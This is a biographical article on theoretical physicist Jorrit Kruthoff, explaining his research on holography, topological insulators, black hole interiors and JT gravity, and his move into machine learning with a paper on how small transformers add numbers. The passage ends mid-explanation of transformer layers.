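# Jorrit Kruthoff: from theoretical physics to safeguards research at Anthropic

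## Training in Twente and Amsterdam, 2010 to 2019

Jorrit Kruthoff (born 1991) is a Dutch theoretical physicist who worked on quantum gravity and the theory of crystals before moving into machine learning. He shares equal first authorship with six others on the January 2025 paper in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, presented Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop users from getting a model to give dangerous help. His doctoral thesis is based on five papers and states what he contributed to each, which is unusual in fields where authors are often listed alphabetically.

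Kruthoff's thesis, *Physics at the edge* (2019), opens with the sentence "I never wanted to be a theoretical physicist." When he finished school in 2010, he wanted to do practical physics, such as building a machine that could fly to Mars or help cure diseases. He started with experimental physics at the University of Twente. After two years he realised that he wanted to know how it all really worked, and he later moved to Amsterdam for a master's in theoretical physics. He then joined the University of Amsterdam's string theory group as a doctoral student. *J. Kruthoff, 1991*, an entry in the university's register of graduates, records that he received his doctorate with distinction on 5 July 2019, with Jan de Boer as supervisor and Jasper van Wezel as assistant supervisor. He then took a research post at Stanford.

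De Boer works on string theory, while van Wezel's group studies condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. Kruthoff says he worked on both subjects partly because he still wanted to do theory that stays close to experiment. The abstract of *Physics at the edge* describes a theme shared by the two halves of the thesis. In some physical situations, a description of what happens at the edge of a material or a spacetime can replace a description of the interior.

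### Holography

The spacetime half starts from a formula about black holes. Jacob Bekenstein proposed, and Stephen Hawking put on a thermodynamic footing, that a black hole has an entropy

$$S = \frac{A}{4G},$$

where $A$ is the area of its horizon and $G$ is Newton's constant, in units that set the other constants of nature to one. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what an observer sees from outside. For a gas in a spherical container it grows with the volume, so a container of twice the radius holds eight times the entropy. A black hole of twice the radius has only four times the entropy, because its area has grown fourfold. Its microscopic ingredients therefore seem to live on a surface. In 1993 Gerard 't Hooft generalised the point and suggested that the degrees of freedom on a surface around a region are enough to describe everything inside it. Physicists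 call this idea holography: a theory of gravity in a region is equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary.

Juan Maldacena found the best-studied case within string theory in 1997. The AdS/CFT correspondence links gravity in anti-de Sitter space (AdS), a spacetime of constant negative curvature, to a conformal field theory (CFT) on its boundary, that is, a quantum field theory that looks the same at every length scale. The geometry shows why the boundary theory has this property. Distances in AdS follow from

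$$ds^2 = \frac{\ell^2}{z^2}\left(dz^2 + \eta_{\mu\nu}\,dx^\mu dx^\nu\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets the curvature, $z$ measures depth into the space and the $x^\mu$ are the ordinary coordinates of flat spacetime. Multiply $z$ and every $x^\mu$ by the same number and the factors cancel, so nothing has changed. At the boundary, $z = 0$, only the $x^\mu$ remain, and the theory that lives there must be indifferent to a change of scale. The depth $z$ has a meaning on the boundary too. It corresponds to a length scale, with the region near $z = 0$ matching the shortest lengths and highest energies.

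Much of holography's appeal is that the boundary theory is an ordinary quantum theory, which physicists know how to handle in principle. But a CFT picked at random does not correspond to anything resembling Einstein's gravity, and Kruthoff's first holography paper is about which CFTs do.

### Which conformal field theories can describe gravity

Kruthoff first works through gravity in three spacetime dimensions, where the answer is easiest to see. The matching CFT has two dimensions. Its central charge, $c$, is a rough measure of its degrees of freedom and obeys $c = 3\ell/2G$. Gravity behaves classically only if $G$ is small, so one condition on the CFT is that $c$ must be large.

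A second requirement comes from thermodynamics. In AdS, a hot gas in otherwise empty space competes with a black hole at a given temperature $T = 1/\beta$. In units where $\ell = 1$ and the boundary is a circle of length $2\pi$, their free energies are $-1/8G$ and $-\pi^2/2G\beta^2$, respectively, and the state with the lower free energy dominates. The two are equal at $T = 1/2\pi$, and above that temperature the black hole dominates. A CFT that describes gravity must reproduce this sudden switch.

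Any two-dimensional CFT reproduces part of what gravity requires. At finite temperature, time is treated as a circle of length $\beta$. Space is also a circle, so the theory lives on a torus, and either circle can be called time. The partition function $Z$, the sum over all states weighted by $e^{-\beta E}$, therefore satisfies $Z(\beta) = Z(4\pi^2/\beta)$. At very low temperature only the vacuum, with energy $-c/12$, contributes, so $\log Z \approx c\beta/12$. Swapping the circles gives $\log Z \approx \pi^2 c/3\beta$ at very high temperature. Gravity requires these same two expressions, but it requires them to hold all the way to the crossing point, whereas in a general CFT they hold only at the extremes. Too many low-energy states would make them fail in between. Hartman, Keller and Stoica (2014), in *Universal Spectrum of 2d Conformal Field Theory in the Large c Limit*, showed that a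 large $c$ and a sparse set of light states are enough to prevent this. Roughly, the number of light states at energy $E$ must not exceed $e^{2\pi(E + c/12)}$.

*Universality of sparse d>2 conformal field theory at large N* (Belin, de Boer and colleagues, 2016), which has Kruthoff among its six authors, extended this to CFTs in more than two dimensions. There, swapping time with a spatial circle generally changes the shape of the theory's space, so the relation between high and low temperatures holds only on special tori. Symmetry also no longer fixes the vacuum energy, which on a space with sides $L_1 < L_2$ contains an unknown function of $L_1/L_2$ that differs from theory to theory. A CFT on a torus has the phase structure of gravity if and only if the vacuum dominates the partition function for every choice of circle as time except the shortest. This condition is much stricter than the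 one in two dimensions.

To find theories that meet this condition, they took $N$ copies of a "seed" theory and treated arrangements that differ only in the order of the copies as the same. This works, with the switch at the same temperature as in gravity, only if the unknown function in the seed's vacuum energy is assumed to be zero. Kruthoff did most of the computations on these copied theories and used a special torus to prove how sparse the spectrum must be when that function is zero.

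The paper's conditions are necessary and sufficient for a CFT to have the right free energy, but only necessary for it to reproduce Einstein gravity. Belin and colleagues note that such a theory also needs some way to suppress additional higher-spin fields, and they imposed no condition to ensure this. The thesis abstract therefore overstates the result when it describes the conditions as necessary and sufficient for a CFT to reproduce Einstein gravity.

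### Moving the boundary to a finite distance

AdS has infinite spatial volume and a boundary infinitely far away. Our universe appears to be closer to de Sitter space, which has positive curvature and lacks the boundary that the standard construction uses. The second holography paper addresses one part of this problem, finite volume, while staying within AdS. The idea is to put a wall at a finite distance, discard everything beyond it, and work out what theory is defined on the wall. Kruthoff credits this idea to McGough and colleagues, who had proposed it for gravity in three dimensions.

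Since distance from the centre corresponds to energy on the boundary, cutting off the outer region means changing the CFT at high energies and leaving its low-energy behaviour alone. Hartman, Kruthoff and colleagues (2018), in *Holography at finite cutoff with a $T^2$ deformation*, found the required change in higher dimensions. For a flat wall and no matter it is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \lambda} = \int d^dx \left( T_{ij}T^{ij} - \frac{1}{d-1}\left(T^i{}_i\right)^2 \right).$$

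Here $S$ is the action that defines the boundary theory (no longer the entropy), $T_{ij}$ is the stress tensor, which records the density and flow of energy and momentum, and $\lambda$ measures how far the wall has moved in. At $\lambda = 0$ the theory is the original CFT. To increase $\lambda$, one adds the bracketed term to the action in small steps, recomputing $T_{ij}$ for the new theory after each step. This is called the $T^2$ deformation because the added term is quadratic in $T$.

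Why this combination? Einstein's equations restrict how any surface may bend within the surrounding space. The stress tensor on the wall is itself built from that bending, so the restriction turns into an equation for $T_{ij}$:

$$T^i{}_i = -4\pi G \left( T_{ij}T^{ij} - \frac{1}{d-1}\left(T^i{}_i\right)^2 \right).$$

The left-hand side is the trace of the stress tensor. In a CFT on flat space, it is zero because the theory has no preferred scale. At a finite wall, it equals the $T^2$ term. Kruthoff found the deforming operator for curved walls, which includes extra terms built from the wall's curvature. He derived it both from this trace equation and from the Wheeler-DeWitt equation, the quantum form of the same restriction. He also suggested studying correlations in terms of momentum, which simplified that part of the analysis.

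Hartman and colleagues compared energy levels, thermodynamics and two-point correlations on the two sides and found that they agree. This agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. They point out that, in their simplest example, the check is bound to succeed because they constructed the boundary theory so that both sides obey the same equation. They showed that the prescription is consistent for classical gravity and to leading order in a large number of degrees of freedom, but they did not find a procedure within quantum field theory that would produce the deformation without taking the equations of gravity as input.

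A reflecting wall acts on gravity as if negative masses sat on the far side, which might let signals travel faster than light. The boundary theory may also fail to make sense at high enough energies. Hartman and colleagues set both problems aside by working only below the cutoff. *Cauchy Slice Holography* (2022) presents the construction as the usual form of finite-distance AdS/CFT, with the deformed theory on a "brick wall" around a finite interior.

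### Topological insulators and the counting of bands

The other half of the thesis concerns solids. Electrons in a crystal travel as waves, each with a momentum, and only certain energies are possible for each momentum. Across all momenta, these energies form bands. In an insulator, the electrons fill some bands completely, and an energy gap separates these from the empty ones. Two insulators belong to the same topological phase if one can be deformed into the other without closing the gap or breaking the crystal's symmetry. A topological insulator insulates inside but conducts at its edge, and small changes to the material cannot remove this property.

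The classic label for such a phase is the Chern number, an integer that measures how the electron waves twist over the whole range of momenta. The sideways (Hall) conductance of a two-dimensional sample equals the Chern number times the constant $e^2/h$. By 2016 physicists had a tenfold table of phases, sorted by whether a material respects time reversal and two related symmetries. The table leaves out the rotation and reflection symmetries that the crystal lattices of real materials have.

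*Topological classification of crystalline insulators through band structure combinatorics* (2016) filled much of that gap with elementary counting. Kruthoff and de Boer wrote it with van Wezel, Charles Kane of the University of Pennsylvania and Robert-Jan Slager of the Max Planck Institute in Dresden, and *Physical Review X* published it in 2017. It deals with class A, the materials that have none of the three symmetries in the tenfold table.

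Take a two-dimensional crystal whose only symmetry, besides repetition, is a rotation by half a turn; crystallographers call this symmetry group p2. The rotation sends momentum $\mathbf{k}$ to $-\mathbf{k}$. Momenta in a crystal repeat with period $2\pi$ (for atoms one unit apart), so $\pi$ and $-\pi$ are the same, and four momenta are mapped to themselves: $\Gamma = (0,0)$, $X = (\pi,0)$, $Y = (0,\pi)$ and $M = (\pi,\pi)$. At each of these, every band is either even or odd under the rotation, with eigenvalue $+1$ or $-1$. Write $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the numbers of filled even and odd bands. Four points with two numbers each make eight integers. They are not independent, because an insulator has the same total number of filled bands at every momentum:

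$$n_+^{\Gamma} + n_-^{\Gamma} = n_+^{X} + n_-^{X} = n_+^{Y} + n_-^{Y} = n_+^{M} + n_-^{M}.$$

These three equations leave $8 - 3 = 5$ independent integers. The Chern number brings the total to six, which matches the number Kruthoff and colleagues list for p2.

The integers label phases because they cannot change while the gap between filled and empty bands stays open. An odd band can replace an even filled band at $M$ only if the filled band swaps with an empty one at that point, which requires the gap to close.

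Reflections add more relations between the special points, because they leave whole lines of momenta fixed, and a band that is odd along such a line must also be odd at its ends. Reflections also force the Chern number to zero. For p4mm, the group with all the symmetries of a square, there are 14 integers and six relations, of which five are independent, so nine integers remain. The same method works in three dimensions.

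| Symmetry group | Band counts | Independent relations | Chern number | Integers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p2 (half-turn only) | 8 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| p2gg (half-turn and glide reflections) | 10 | 7 | none | 3 |
| p4mm (symmetries of a square) | 14 | 5 | none | 9 |
| $Pm\bar{3}m$ (symmetries of a cube, three dimensions) | 40 | 18 | none | 22 |

Kruthoff and colleagues did this for all 17 symmetry groups of two-dimensional crystals and used the integers to work out what happens between phases. In a p2 crystal, exchanging a filled and an empty band at a special point turns one insulator directly into another. In a p4mm crystal, an even and an odd band can cross on a reflection line without repelling each other. The gap then stays closed at the crossing, and the material is a semimetal until a second exchange at the other end of the line removes the crossing.

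*Topology in time-reversal symmetric crystals* (Kruthoff, de Boer and van Wezel, 2017) extended the counting to materials with time-reversal symmetry. According to the thesis, Kruthoff was responsible for most of the computations in both counting papers and wrote the first draft of each.

### Checking the counts against K-theory

Counting can show that two phases differ, but showing that the list of labels is complete also requires K-theory, a branch of mathematics that classifies vector bundles. A vector bundle is a family of vector spaces, one attached to each point of some surface. The family can be twisted as a whole even though each small piece looks untwisted, like a Möbius strip. The filled electron states at each momentum span a vector space, so an insulator defines a vector bundle over the torus of momenta. In 2013, Daniel Freed and Gregory Moore had proposed which version of K-theory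 takes the crystal's symmetries into account, but its groups are very hard to compute, even though they are easy to define.

The counting paper had already reported that its results agreed with K-theory for all 17 two-dimensional groups in class A and for the cubic example. Stehouwer, de Boer, Kruthoff and the mathematician Hessel Posthuma then worked out a systematic method in *Classification of crystalline topological insulators through K-theory* (2018). They cut the torus of momenta into points, line segments and patches that respect the symmetry, classified the bundles on each piece, and kept only the combinations that fit together. The points give the band counts, and the patches give the Chern number.

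Time-reversal symmetry was the harder test because it can produce labels that take only two values, which a simple count of integers would miss. In the 2017 paper, Kruthoff, de Boer and van Wezel had pictured these labels as pairs of opposite vortices in the electron waves, stuck at special momenta. For electrons in a crystal with quarter-turn rotation symmetry, this picture predicts three such labels, one for each special momentum, counting momenta related by the symmetry as one. Stehouwer and colleagues carried out the full K-theory calculation for this case, the first of its kind, and also found three.

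Stehouwer and colleagues acknowledge that they showed this agreement only for the examples they computed. For a crystal with a half-turn rotation in class AI, where reversing time twice changes nothing, their method left two possible answers, and they used an additional argument to choose between them. They also qualified a claim in the 2016 preprint of the counting paper that two-valued labels do not occur in class A in two or three dimensions. By 2018 there were three-dimensional examples, although two published calculations disagreed for one crystal group. The counting method therefore gives a complete classification of two-dimensional crystals in class A, but in three dimensions it gives all the integer labels and may miss some of the two-valued ones.

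Kruthoff played a smaller and different role in this last paper. He helped write many parts of it so that both physicists and mathematicians could read them, and he suggested a simpler way to compute one of its main ingredients, the list of ways electron states can transform at each special momentum.

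## Black holes and simplified gravity at Stanford and Princeton, 2019 to 2024

Kruthoff was a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford University from 2019 to 2022. He then became a member of the School of Natural Sciences at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. His IAS profile lists him as a past member but gives no dates. He was still using the Princeton address in February 2024.

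Most of his work in these years concerned what happens inside black holes and what microscopic states they consist of. SciPost's *Contributor info* lists eight papers he published in *SciPost Physics* alone between October 2019 and February 2022, with fifteen different co-authors. The papers described below all list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate who did what.

### From the boundary to the singularity

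In AdS/CFT, a black hole corresponds to the boundary theory at a finite temperature. General relativity predicts that such a black hole contains a singularity, where curvature grows without limit and time ends. The best-known example, the singularity of the uncharged Schwarzschild black hole, is unstable, because even a weak scalar field grows without limit as it approaches the singularity. In *Holographic flows from CFT to the Kasner universe* (2020), Kruthoff and his Stanford colleagues Alexander Frenkel, Sean Hartnoll and Zhengyan Shi worked out what this instability means for the boundary theory.

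They considered black holes in four spacetime dimensions with the metric

$$ds^2 = \frac{1}{z^2}\left(-f e^{-\chi}\,dt^2 + \frac{dz^2}{f} + dx^2 + dy^2\right),$$

where $f$ and $\chi$ depend only on the depth $z$. Setting $f = 1$ and $\chi = 0$ gives empty AdS. The horizon lies where $f = 0$. Beyond it $f$ is negative, which swaps the signs of the first two terms, so $z$ becomes a time and $t$ becomes a direction in space. That direction runs along the Einstein-Rosen bridge, the wormhole that joins the two outside regions of an eternal black hole. The singularity, at $z \to \infty$, lies in the future of anyone who has crossed the horizon.

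Frenkel and colleagues then deformed the boundary theory by adding an operator to it, much as one might add a mass term, with the same strength $\phi_0$ at every place and time. They chose a relevant operator, meaning one whose effects grow at longer distances. In the gravitational description, the deformation switches on a scalar field $\phi$ at the boundary, and the field grows with depth. They solved Einstein's equations numerically, starting at the horizon and working outwards to the boundary and inwards to the singularity. The solutions depend only on the ratio of $\phi_0$ to the temperature $T$.

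Nothing dramatic happens at the horizon. Far inside, however, the geometry settles into a Kasner universe, a type of cosmology that Edward Kasner described in 1921. Every length in it follows a power of $\tau$, the time left before the singularity:

$$L_t \propto \tau^{p_t}, \qquad L_x = L_y \propto \tau^{p_x}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the length of a fixed stretch of the bridge, and $L_x$ and $L_y$ are lengths in the other two directions. The scalar field grows as $-\sqrt{2}\,p_\phi \log\tau$. The exponents obey

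$$p_t + 2p_x = 1, \qquad p_\phi^2 + p_t^2 + 2p_x^2 = 1.$$

The first relation means the volume of any piece of space shrinks in proportion to $\tau$. The second links the growth of the scalar field to how unequally the directions shrink or stretch. For Schwarzschild, $p_t = -1/3$, $p_x = 2/3$ and $p_\phi = 0$, and the sums are $-1/3 + 4/3 = 1$ and $0 + 1/9 + 8/9 = 1$. The negative exponent means the bridge stretches without limit while the other two directions shrink. A scalar field also allows $p_t = 0$, $p_x = 1/2$ and $p_\phi^2 = 1/2$, which gives $0 + 1 = 1$ and $1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1$.

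| $p_t$ | $p_x$ | $p_\phi^2$ | Behaviour near $\tau = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1/3$ | $2/3$ | $0$ | Schwarzschild: the bridge stretches, the other directions shrink |
| $0$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | The bridge keeps its length, the other directions shrink |
| $1/3$ | $1/3$ | $2/3$ | All three directions shrink at the same rate |
| $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | A smooth horizon, with no singularity there |

In the uncharged black holes, the deformation raises $p_t$ above $-1/3$, but $p_t$ always stays below the dividing line at $p_t = 0$. Frenkel and colleagues believe that $p_t$ returns to $-1/3$ when $\phi_0/T$ becomes very large, although their numerical calculations are delicate in that limit.

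Someone with access only to the boundary theory could, in principle, measure $p_t$. The correlation between two heavy operators, one on each side of the eternal black hole, depends on the length of a path through the bridge. As the boundary time $t$ approaches a particular value $t_{\rm sing}$, the path passes ever closer to the singularity, and its length acquires a term proportional to $|t - t_{\rm sing}|^{-1/p_t}$. For Schwarzschild the power is 3, and the term is indistinguishable from ordinary corrections that come from the rest of the geometry. If $p_t$ were $-0.3$, the power would be $10/3$, which those corrections cannot produce. However, this path does not contribute to the correlation at ordinary times. Finding it requires extending the correlation function to complex times, so the term is a mathematical signature that an experiment on the boundary would not show directly.

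The deformation is also a very special case because it is the same everywhere. Frenkel and colleagues note that a generic singularity should vary wildly from place to place.

### Why inner horizons disappear

The standard solution for a charged black hole, known as Reissner-Nordström, has a second horizon inside the first, called a Cauchy horizon. The complete state of the world at one moment determines everything up to this horizon, but beyond it an observer could receive signals from a singularity about which the initial conditions contain no information. Roger Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture holds that such horizons are artefacts of highly symmetric solutions and do not form from generic initial conditions.

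Hartnoll, Horowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Gravitational duals to the grand canonical ensemble abhor Cauchy horizons*, asked whether a Cauchy horizon survives a deformation of the boundary theory. Gary Horowitz of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Jorge Santos of Cambridge joined Hartnoll and Kruthoff for this paper. For relevant deformations the answer is no, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that there are two horizons, at $z_{\mathcal H}$ and $z_{\mathcal I}$. Multiplying the scalar field's equation of motion by $\phi$ and integrating from one to the other gives

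$$\int_{z_{\mathcal H}}^{z_{\mathcal I}} w(z)\left[z^2 f\,(\phi')^2 + m^2\phi^2\right]dz = 0,$$

where the weight $w = e^{-\chi/2}/z^4$ is always positive. The integral is zero because it equals a difference of two terms proportional to $f$, which vanishes at both horizons. Between the horizons $f$ is negative. In this model a relevant operator corresponds to a scalar field with $m^2 \le 0$, so neither term in the brackets can be positive. The integral can vanish only if $\phi$ is zero everywhere, which means that there was no deformation in the first place.

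Without the inner horizon, spacetime ends at a Kasner singularity that lies in the future of everything inside the black hole. Initial conditions then determine the whole classical interior, because the region where prediction would have failed no longer exists. In the January 2021 Institute for Advanced Study seminar *Classical Aspects of Black Hole Interiors*, Kruthoff presented this as motivation for a "holographic" version of cosmic censorship.

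The holographic version is weaker than Penrose's. Much of the usual problem is showing that disturbances outside a black hole fade slowly enough to destroy the inner horizon, and a boundary source that never switches off avoids this difficulty. The holographic version also has exceptions. An irrelevant operator, whose effects weaken at long distances, can leave the inner horizon intact at one specific temperature. Certain pairs of fields that vary in space can also leave it intact, even with negative $m^2$, if their wavelength is tuned precisely. Hartnoll and colleagues do not count these cases as violations of censorship because they require fine tuning.

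If the deformation is small, the interior looks almost exactly like Reissner-Nordström up to the place where the inner horizon would have been. The bridge then collapses, with any fixed stretch of it shrinking to an exponentially small length in a very short time. The weaker the scalar field, the more sudden the collapse. Afterwards $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1, so all three directions shrink, unlike in the uncharged case. As the deformation goes to zero, $p_t$ generally approaches 1, the value for a smooth horizon, which is how the original solution returns.

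### Inside a holographic superconductor

The scalar field in these examples is imposed from outside, but some charged black holes develop one on their own. Below a critical temperature $T_c$, a charged scalar field condenses around the horizon, and the boundary theory then behaves like a superconductor. Physicists had studied the exterior of these black holes for over a decade. The same four collaborators studied the interior in *Diving into a holographic superconductor* (Hartnoll, Horowitz and colleagues, 2020) and proved that it has no smooth inner horizon either.

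Just below $T_c$ the interior passes through several stages. First the bridge collapses, as before. The scalar field then oscillates rapidly, in a gravitational counterpart of the Josephson effect in real superconductors, and the geometry settles into a Kasner universe. If its $p_t$ is positive, it stays that way until the singularity. If $p_t$ is negative, the bridge grows for a while, but the electric field eventually becomes important and changes the exponent according to

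$$p_t \to -\frac{p_t}{2p_t + 1}.$$

A value of $-1/5$, for example, becomes $+1/3$, and the bridge begins to shrink. Hartnoll and colleagues call this a Kasner inversion.

Whether an inversion happens depends very sensitively on the temperature. In one set of numerical solutions it occurs at $0.986\,T_c$ but not at $0.987\,T_c$. The exponent after the oscillations depends on a quantity of the form

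$$A\sin\left(\frac{B}{1 - T/T_c} + C\right),$$

which swings back and forth infinitely many times as $T$ approaches $T_c$. Some inversions are so abrupt that they set off new oscillations, and those can lead to further inversions. This makes the final exponent a fractal-like function of temperature. The evidence for the later steps is mainly analytical. The only sign of a second inversion in the numerical solutions was at a depth of about $z = 10^{20322}$. Classical gravity should fail close enough to the singularity, and Hartnoll and colleagues acknowledge that string or quantum effects may cut off the infinite pattern near $T_c$.

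Other physicists have continued this line of work. *Constraints on Kasner Exponents from Holography and Energy Conditions* (2026) cites the first of the three papers and several later studies of Kasner interiors, including one from August 2026.

### The factorisation puzzle

These calculations treat gravity classically. To study the microscopic states of a black hole, Kruthoff turned to dilaton gravity, a simplified kind of gravity in two spacetime dimensions with one extra field, the dilaton $\Phi$. In its simplest version, Jackiw-Teitelboim (JT) gravity, the dilaton forces the curvature to equal $-2$ everywhere. The theory then reduces to a sum over surfaces of that curvature, which physicists can compute exactly.

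The sum leads to a contradiction. Take two quantum systems that have nothing to do with each other, at inverse temperatures $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Their joint partition function must be the product $Z(\beta_1)Z(\beta_2)$. On the gravity side, each system corresponds to a boundary, and the rules require a sum over all surfaces that end on the two boundaries. Some of these surfaces are pairs of separate discs, which give a product. Others are wormholes that connect one boundary to the other, and they add something that is not a product:

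$$Z(\beta_1, \beta_2) \neq Z(\beta_1)\,Z(\beta_2).$$

The simplest wormhole contributes less than the pair of discs by a factor of about $e^{-2S_0}$, where $S_0$ is the black hole's entropy at zero temperature. This contribution is tiny, but an exact equivalence allows no difference between its two sides.

One solution is to replace the single boundary system with an average over many. Suppose that $Z$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Its average is 2, but the average of $Z^2$ is 5, not $2^2 = 4$. An average over many systems therefore fails to factorise even though each system does. *Solvable Models of Quantum Black Holes* (2022), a review of JT gravity, explains that JT gravity matches an average of this kind, taken over random matrices $H$. Each matrix serves as the boundary system's Hamiltonian, the operator that determines its energy levels. The averaging also explains why JT gravity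 has a continuous range of energies, whereas a single system of this kind would have separate levels.

This solves the puzzle for JT gravity but makes it look like a special case. In the older examples of AdS/CFT from string theory, one theory of gravity corresponds to one boundary theory, so there is little to average over.

### Narrowing the average to one system

Blommaert and Kruthoff (2021), in *Gravity without averaging*, asked what gravity looks like for a single member of the ensemble. Andreas Blommaert was then also at Stanford, and *SciPost Physics* published the paper in February 2022. They chose a target Hamiltonian $H_0$ and added a term that pulls the random matrix towards it:

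$$\mathcal{Z}(\sigma, H_0) = \int dH\, \exp\left(-L\,\mathrm{Tr}\,V(H) - \frac{L}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_0 - H)^2\right).$$

Here $L$ is the size of the matrix and $V$ defines the original ensemble. When $\sigma$ is infinite, the extra term vanishes and the ensemble is unchanged. When $\sigma$ is zero, only $H_0$ is left.

For a simple ensemble of this type they could follow the whole transition. With $8 \times 8$ matrices, the density of energy levels $\rho(E)$ starts as a smooth semicircle and ends as eight spikes at the energies of $H_0$. Factorisation depends on the correlation $C$ between levels at two energies, which is the average of the product of the two densities minus the product of their averages. Here it equals

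$$C(E_1, E_2) = \langle\rho(E_1)\rangle\,\delta(E_1 - E_2) - T(E_1, E_2),$$

where $T$ contains the wormhole. The first term on the right-hand side is present because every level correlates perfectly with itself. As $\sigma$ shrinks, $T$ narrows from a broad ridge into spikes that match this term exactly, and the right-hand side goes to zero. The wormhole does not disappear in this model. It turns into the term that it has to cancel.

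For large $\sigma$, the spacetime description is a sensible theory, JT gravity with a modified dilaton potential. As $\sigma$ decreases, the theory goes through phase transitions in which huge holes multiply and tear spacetime apart, and the approximations behind the gravitational description eventually fail. Blommaert and Kruthoff therefore showed how a single quantum system emerges from the average, but not what its spacetime looks like. They also point out that factorisation doesn't require fixing the entire Hamiltonian.

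### Cancelling the wormholes

Later in 2021 they took a different route with Luca Iliesiu, also at Stanford. In *Gravity factorized* (Blommaert, Iliesiu and Kruthoff, 2021), they assumed that a complete theory of quantum gravity factorises. Eliminating every ingredient except the metric and the dilaton should then leave JT gravity plus corrections, and the result should still factorise. They asked which corrections would make this happen.

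The answer is an interaction that links points on different, disconnected pieces of spacetime. It multiplies the weight of each configuration by the exponential of

$$-\frac{1}{2}\int_0^\infty db\, b\;\mathcal{O}(b)\,\mathcal{O}(b),$$

where $\mathcal{O}(b)$ cuts a hole in spacetime whose edge is a closed geodesic of length $b$. To see why this works, cut the simplest wormhole along its narrowest loop. It falls into two trumpet-shaped halves, and the wormhole's contribution is the product of the two halves, integrated over $b$ with the weight $b\,db$. The new interaction can place one hole on each of two separate pieces of spacetime, which gives the same two trumpets and the same integral with a minus sign. The factor of one half drops out because there are two ways to assign the holes.

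More complicated wormholes also cancel. If $n$ boundaries attach to a common middle piece, each attaches through either an ordinary neck or the new interaction, which contributes a factor of $-1$. The total is therefore proportional to $(1 - 1)^n = 0$, which for two boundaries expands to $1 - 2 + 1$. Two contributions remain for a single boundary, the black hole itself and a smaller "half-wormhole" that encodes the exact energy levels.

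Physicists have successfully used wormholes to calculate, for instance, how the entropy of Hawking radiation rises and falls as a black hole evaporates. Blommaert and colleagues argue that this can work even if wormholes cancel, because such quantities hardly differ from one member of the ensemble to another. The ensemble average, which does include wormholes, is then a very good approximation to the exact answer.

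Blommaert, Iliesiu and Kruthoff (2022), in *Alpha states demystified*, credit Juan Maldacena with the obvious objection that this amounts to deleting wormholes by hand. They give two answers. The first is that the wormholes are still in the sum, and their cancellation is a result of the calculation. The second is that the full theory has separate energy levels, which, as far as they can tell, no one could derive from a theory without wormholes. The second answer is stronger because it identifies a concrete difference between the two theories. But they chose the interaction because it makes the theory factorise. They did not derive it from string theory, and they leave open where it would come from.

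Factorisation also does not guarantee a realistic black hole. In the simplest version of their theory, with no extra local potential, the energy levels are evenly spaced. Physicists expect a black hole's energy levels to be irregularly spaced, with the statistics of a random matrix, because black holes are chaotic.

*The Microstate Physics of JT Gravity and Supergravity* (2022) disputes that JT gravity needs a repair. It treats the ensemble as part of the method of calculation and proposes that a single Hamiltonian underlies JT gravity. On that view, attempts to "tinker with the matrix model" address a problem that comes from misreading the mathematics.

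### A dense gas of blunt defects

JT gravity has another limitation. Its curvature is the same everywhere, so it cannot describe a singularity of the kind that Kruthoff had studied with Hartnoll. Kruthoff and Levine (2024), in *Semi-classical dilaton gravity and the very blunt defect expansion*, considered more general theories in which the curvature depends on the dilaton:

$$R = -U'(\Phi).$$

JT gravity is the case $U = 2\Phi$. Adam Levine was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Kruthoff was at the IAS. Kruthoff had also written his first machine-learning paper there, which was posted a month earlier.

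They added an exponential term to $U$. Earlier work had shown that one can treat such a term as a sum over spacetimes with different numbers of defects. A defect is a point like the tip of a cone made by cutting a wedge out of a paper disc and gluing the edges together. All the extra curvature is at the tip, and the rest of the surface is unchanged. The wider the wedge, the sharper the defect.

Kruthoff and Levine showed that a collection of cone tips, or defects, can add up to a smooth black hole in the classical limit, when Newton's constant $G_N$ goes to zero. The angle missing at each defect shrinks in proportion to $G_N$, while the number of defects grows like $1/G_N$, so their combined curvature stays finite and spreads out like a gas. The defects are drawn towards regions where the dilaton is more negative, but they can be arranged in many more ways when they are spread out, which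 acts as a pressure. The balance between these two effects determines the density of the gas and reproduces the smooth classical geometry.

They also found a problem with the usual way of turning these theories into quantum mechanics, which takes the length of the Einstein-Rosen bridge as the basic variable. For some potentials, it gives a lowest energy that differs very slightly from the exact one. They traced the error to "pacifier" spacetimes, which have enough defects for the missing angles to add up to more than a full turn. These spacetimes contain a closed geodesic, so more than one geodesic can connect the same two boundary points, which makes the length of the bridge ambiguous. Including the pacifiers accounts for the leading part of the discrepancy, apart from a numerical prefactor that Kruthoff and Levine did not fully calculate. They only speculate about what the defect gas implies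 for the singularity.

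## First machine-learning paper: how transformers add numbers, January 2024

*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) appears to be Kruthoff's first public machine-learning work of any kind, whether paper, talk or post. He wrote the preprint alone at the Institute for Advanced Study and posted it on 15 January 2024. In it, he analysed small neural networks that add three-digit numbers and worked out which part of the network handles which part of the sum. There is no sign that a journal or conference published it. His institute profile mentions only quantum gravity and holography.

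Kruthoff wanted to understand, and eventually improve, how large language models do arithmetic, because at the time they often made mistakes when adding whole numbers. He gives no personal reason for taking up the subject. He thanks Venkatesa Chandrasekaran for "initial collaboration" and three others for comments, including Aitor Lewkowycz, whose machine-learning papers he cites.

### What happens inside a transformer

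A transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, works on a row of tokens. In Kruthoff's models, each token is a single digit or symbol. The sum 357 + 218 takes ten positions: three digits, a plus sign, three more digits, and three equals signs marking where the answer goes. At each position $i$, the network stores a list of 128 numbers, $x_i$, and updates it layer by layer.

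Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Leaving out some normalisation steps, it makes the change

$$x_i \to x_i + \sum_j A_{ij}\,V x_j,$$

where $V$ is a matrix that the network learns in training and the weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The weights depend on the contents of both positions, so the network can look in different places for different inputs. A layer can run several of these operations, called heads, side by side. The second part is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately:

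$$x_i \to x_i + W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x_i).$$

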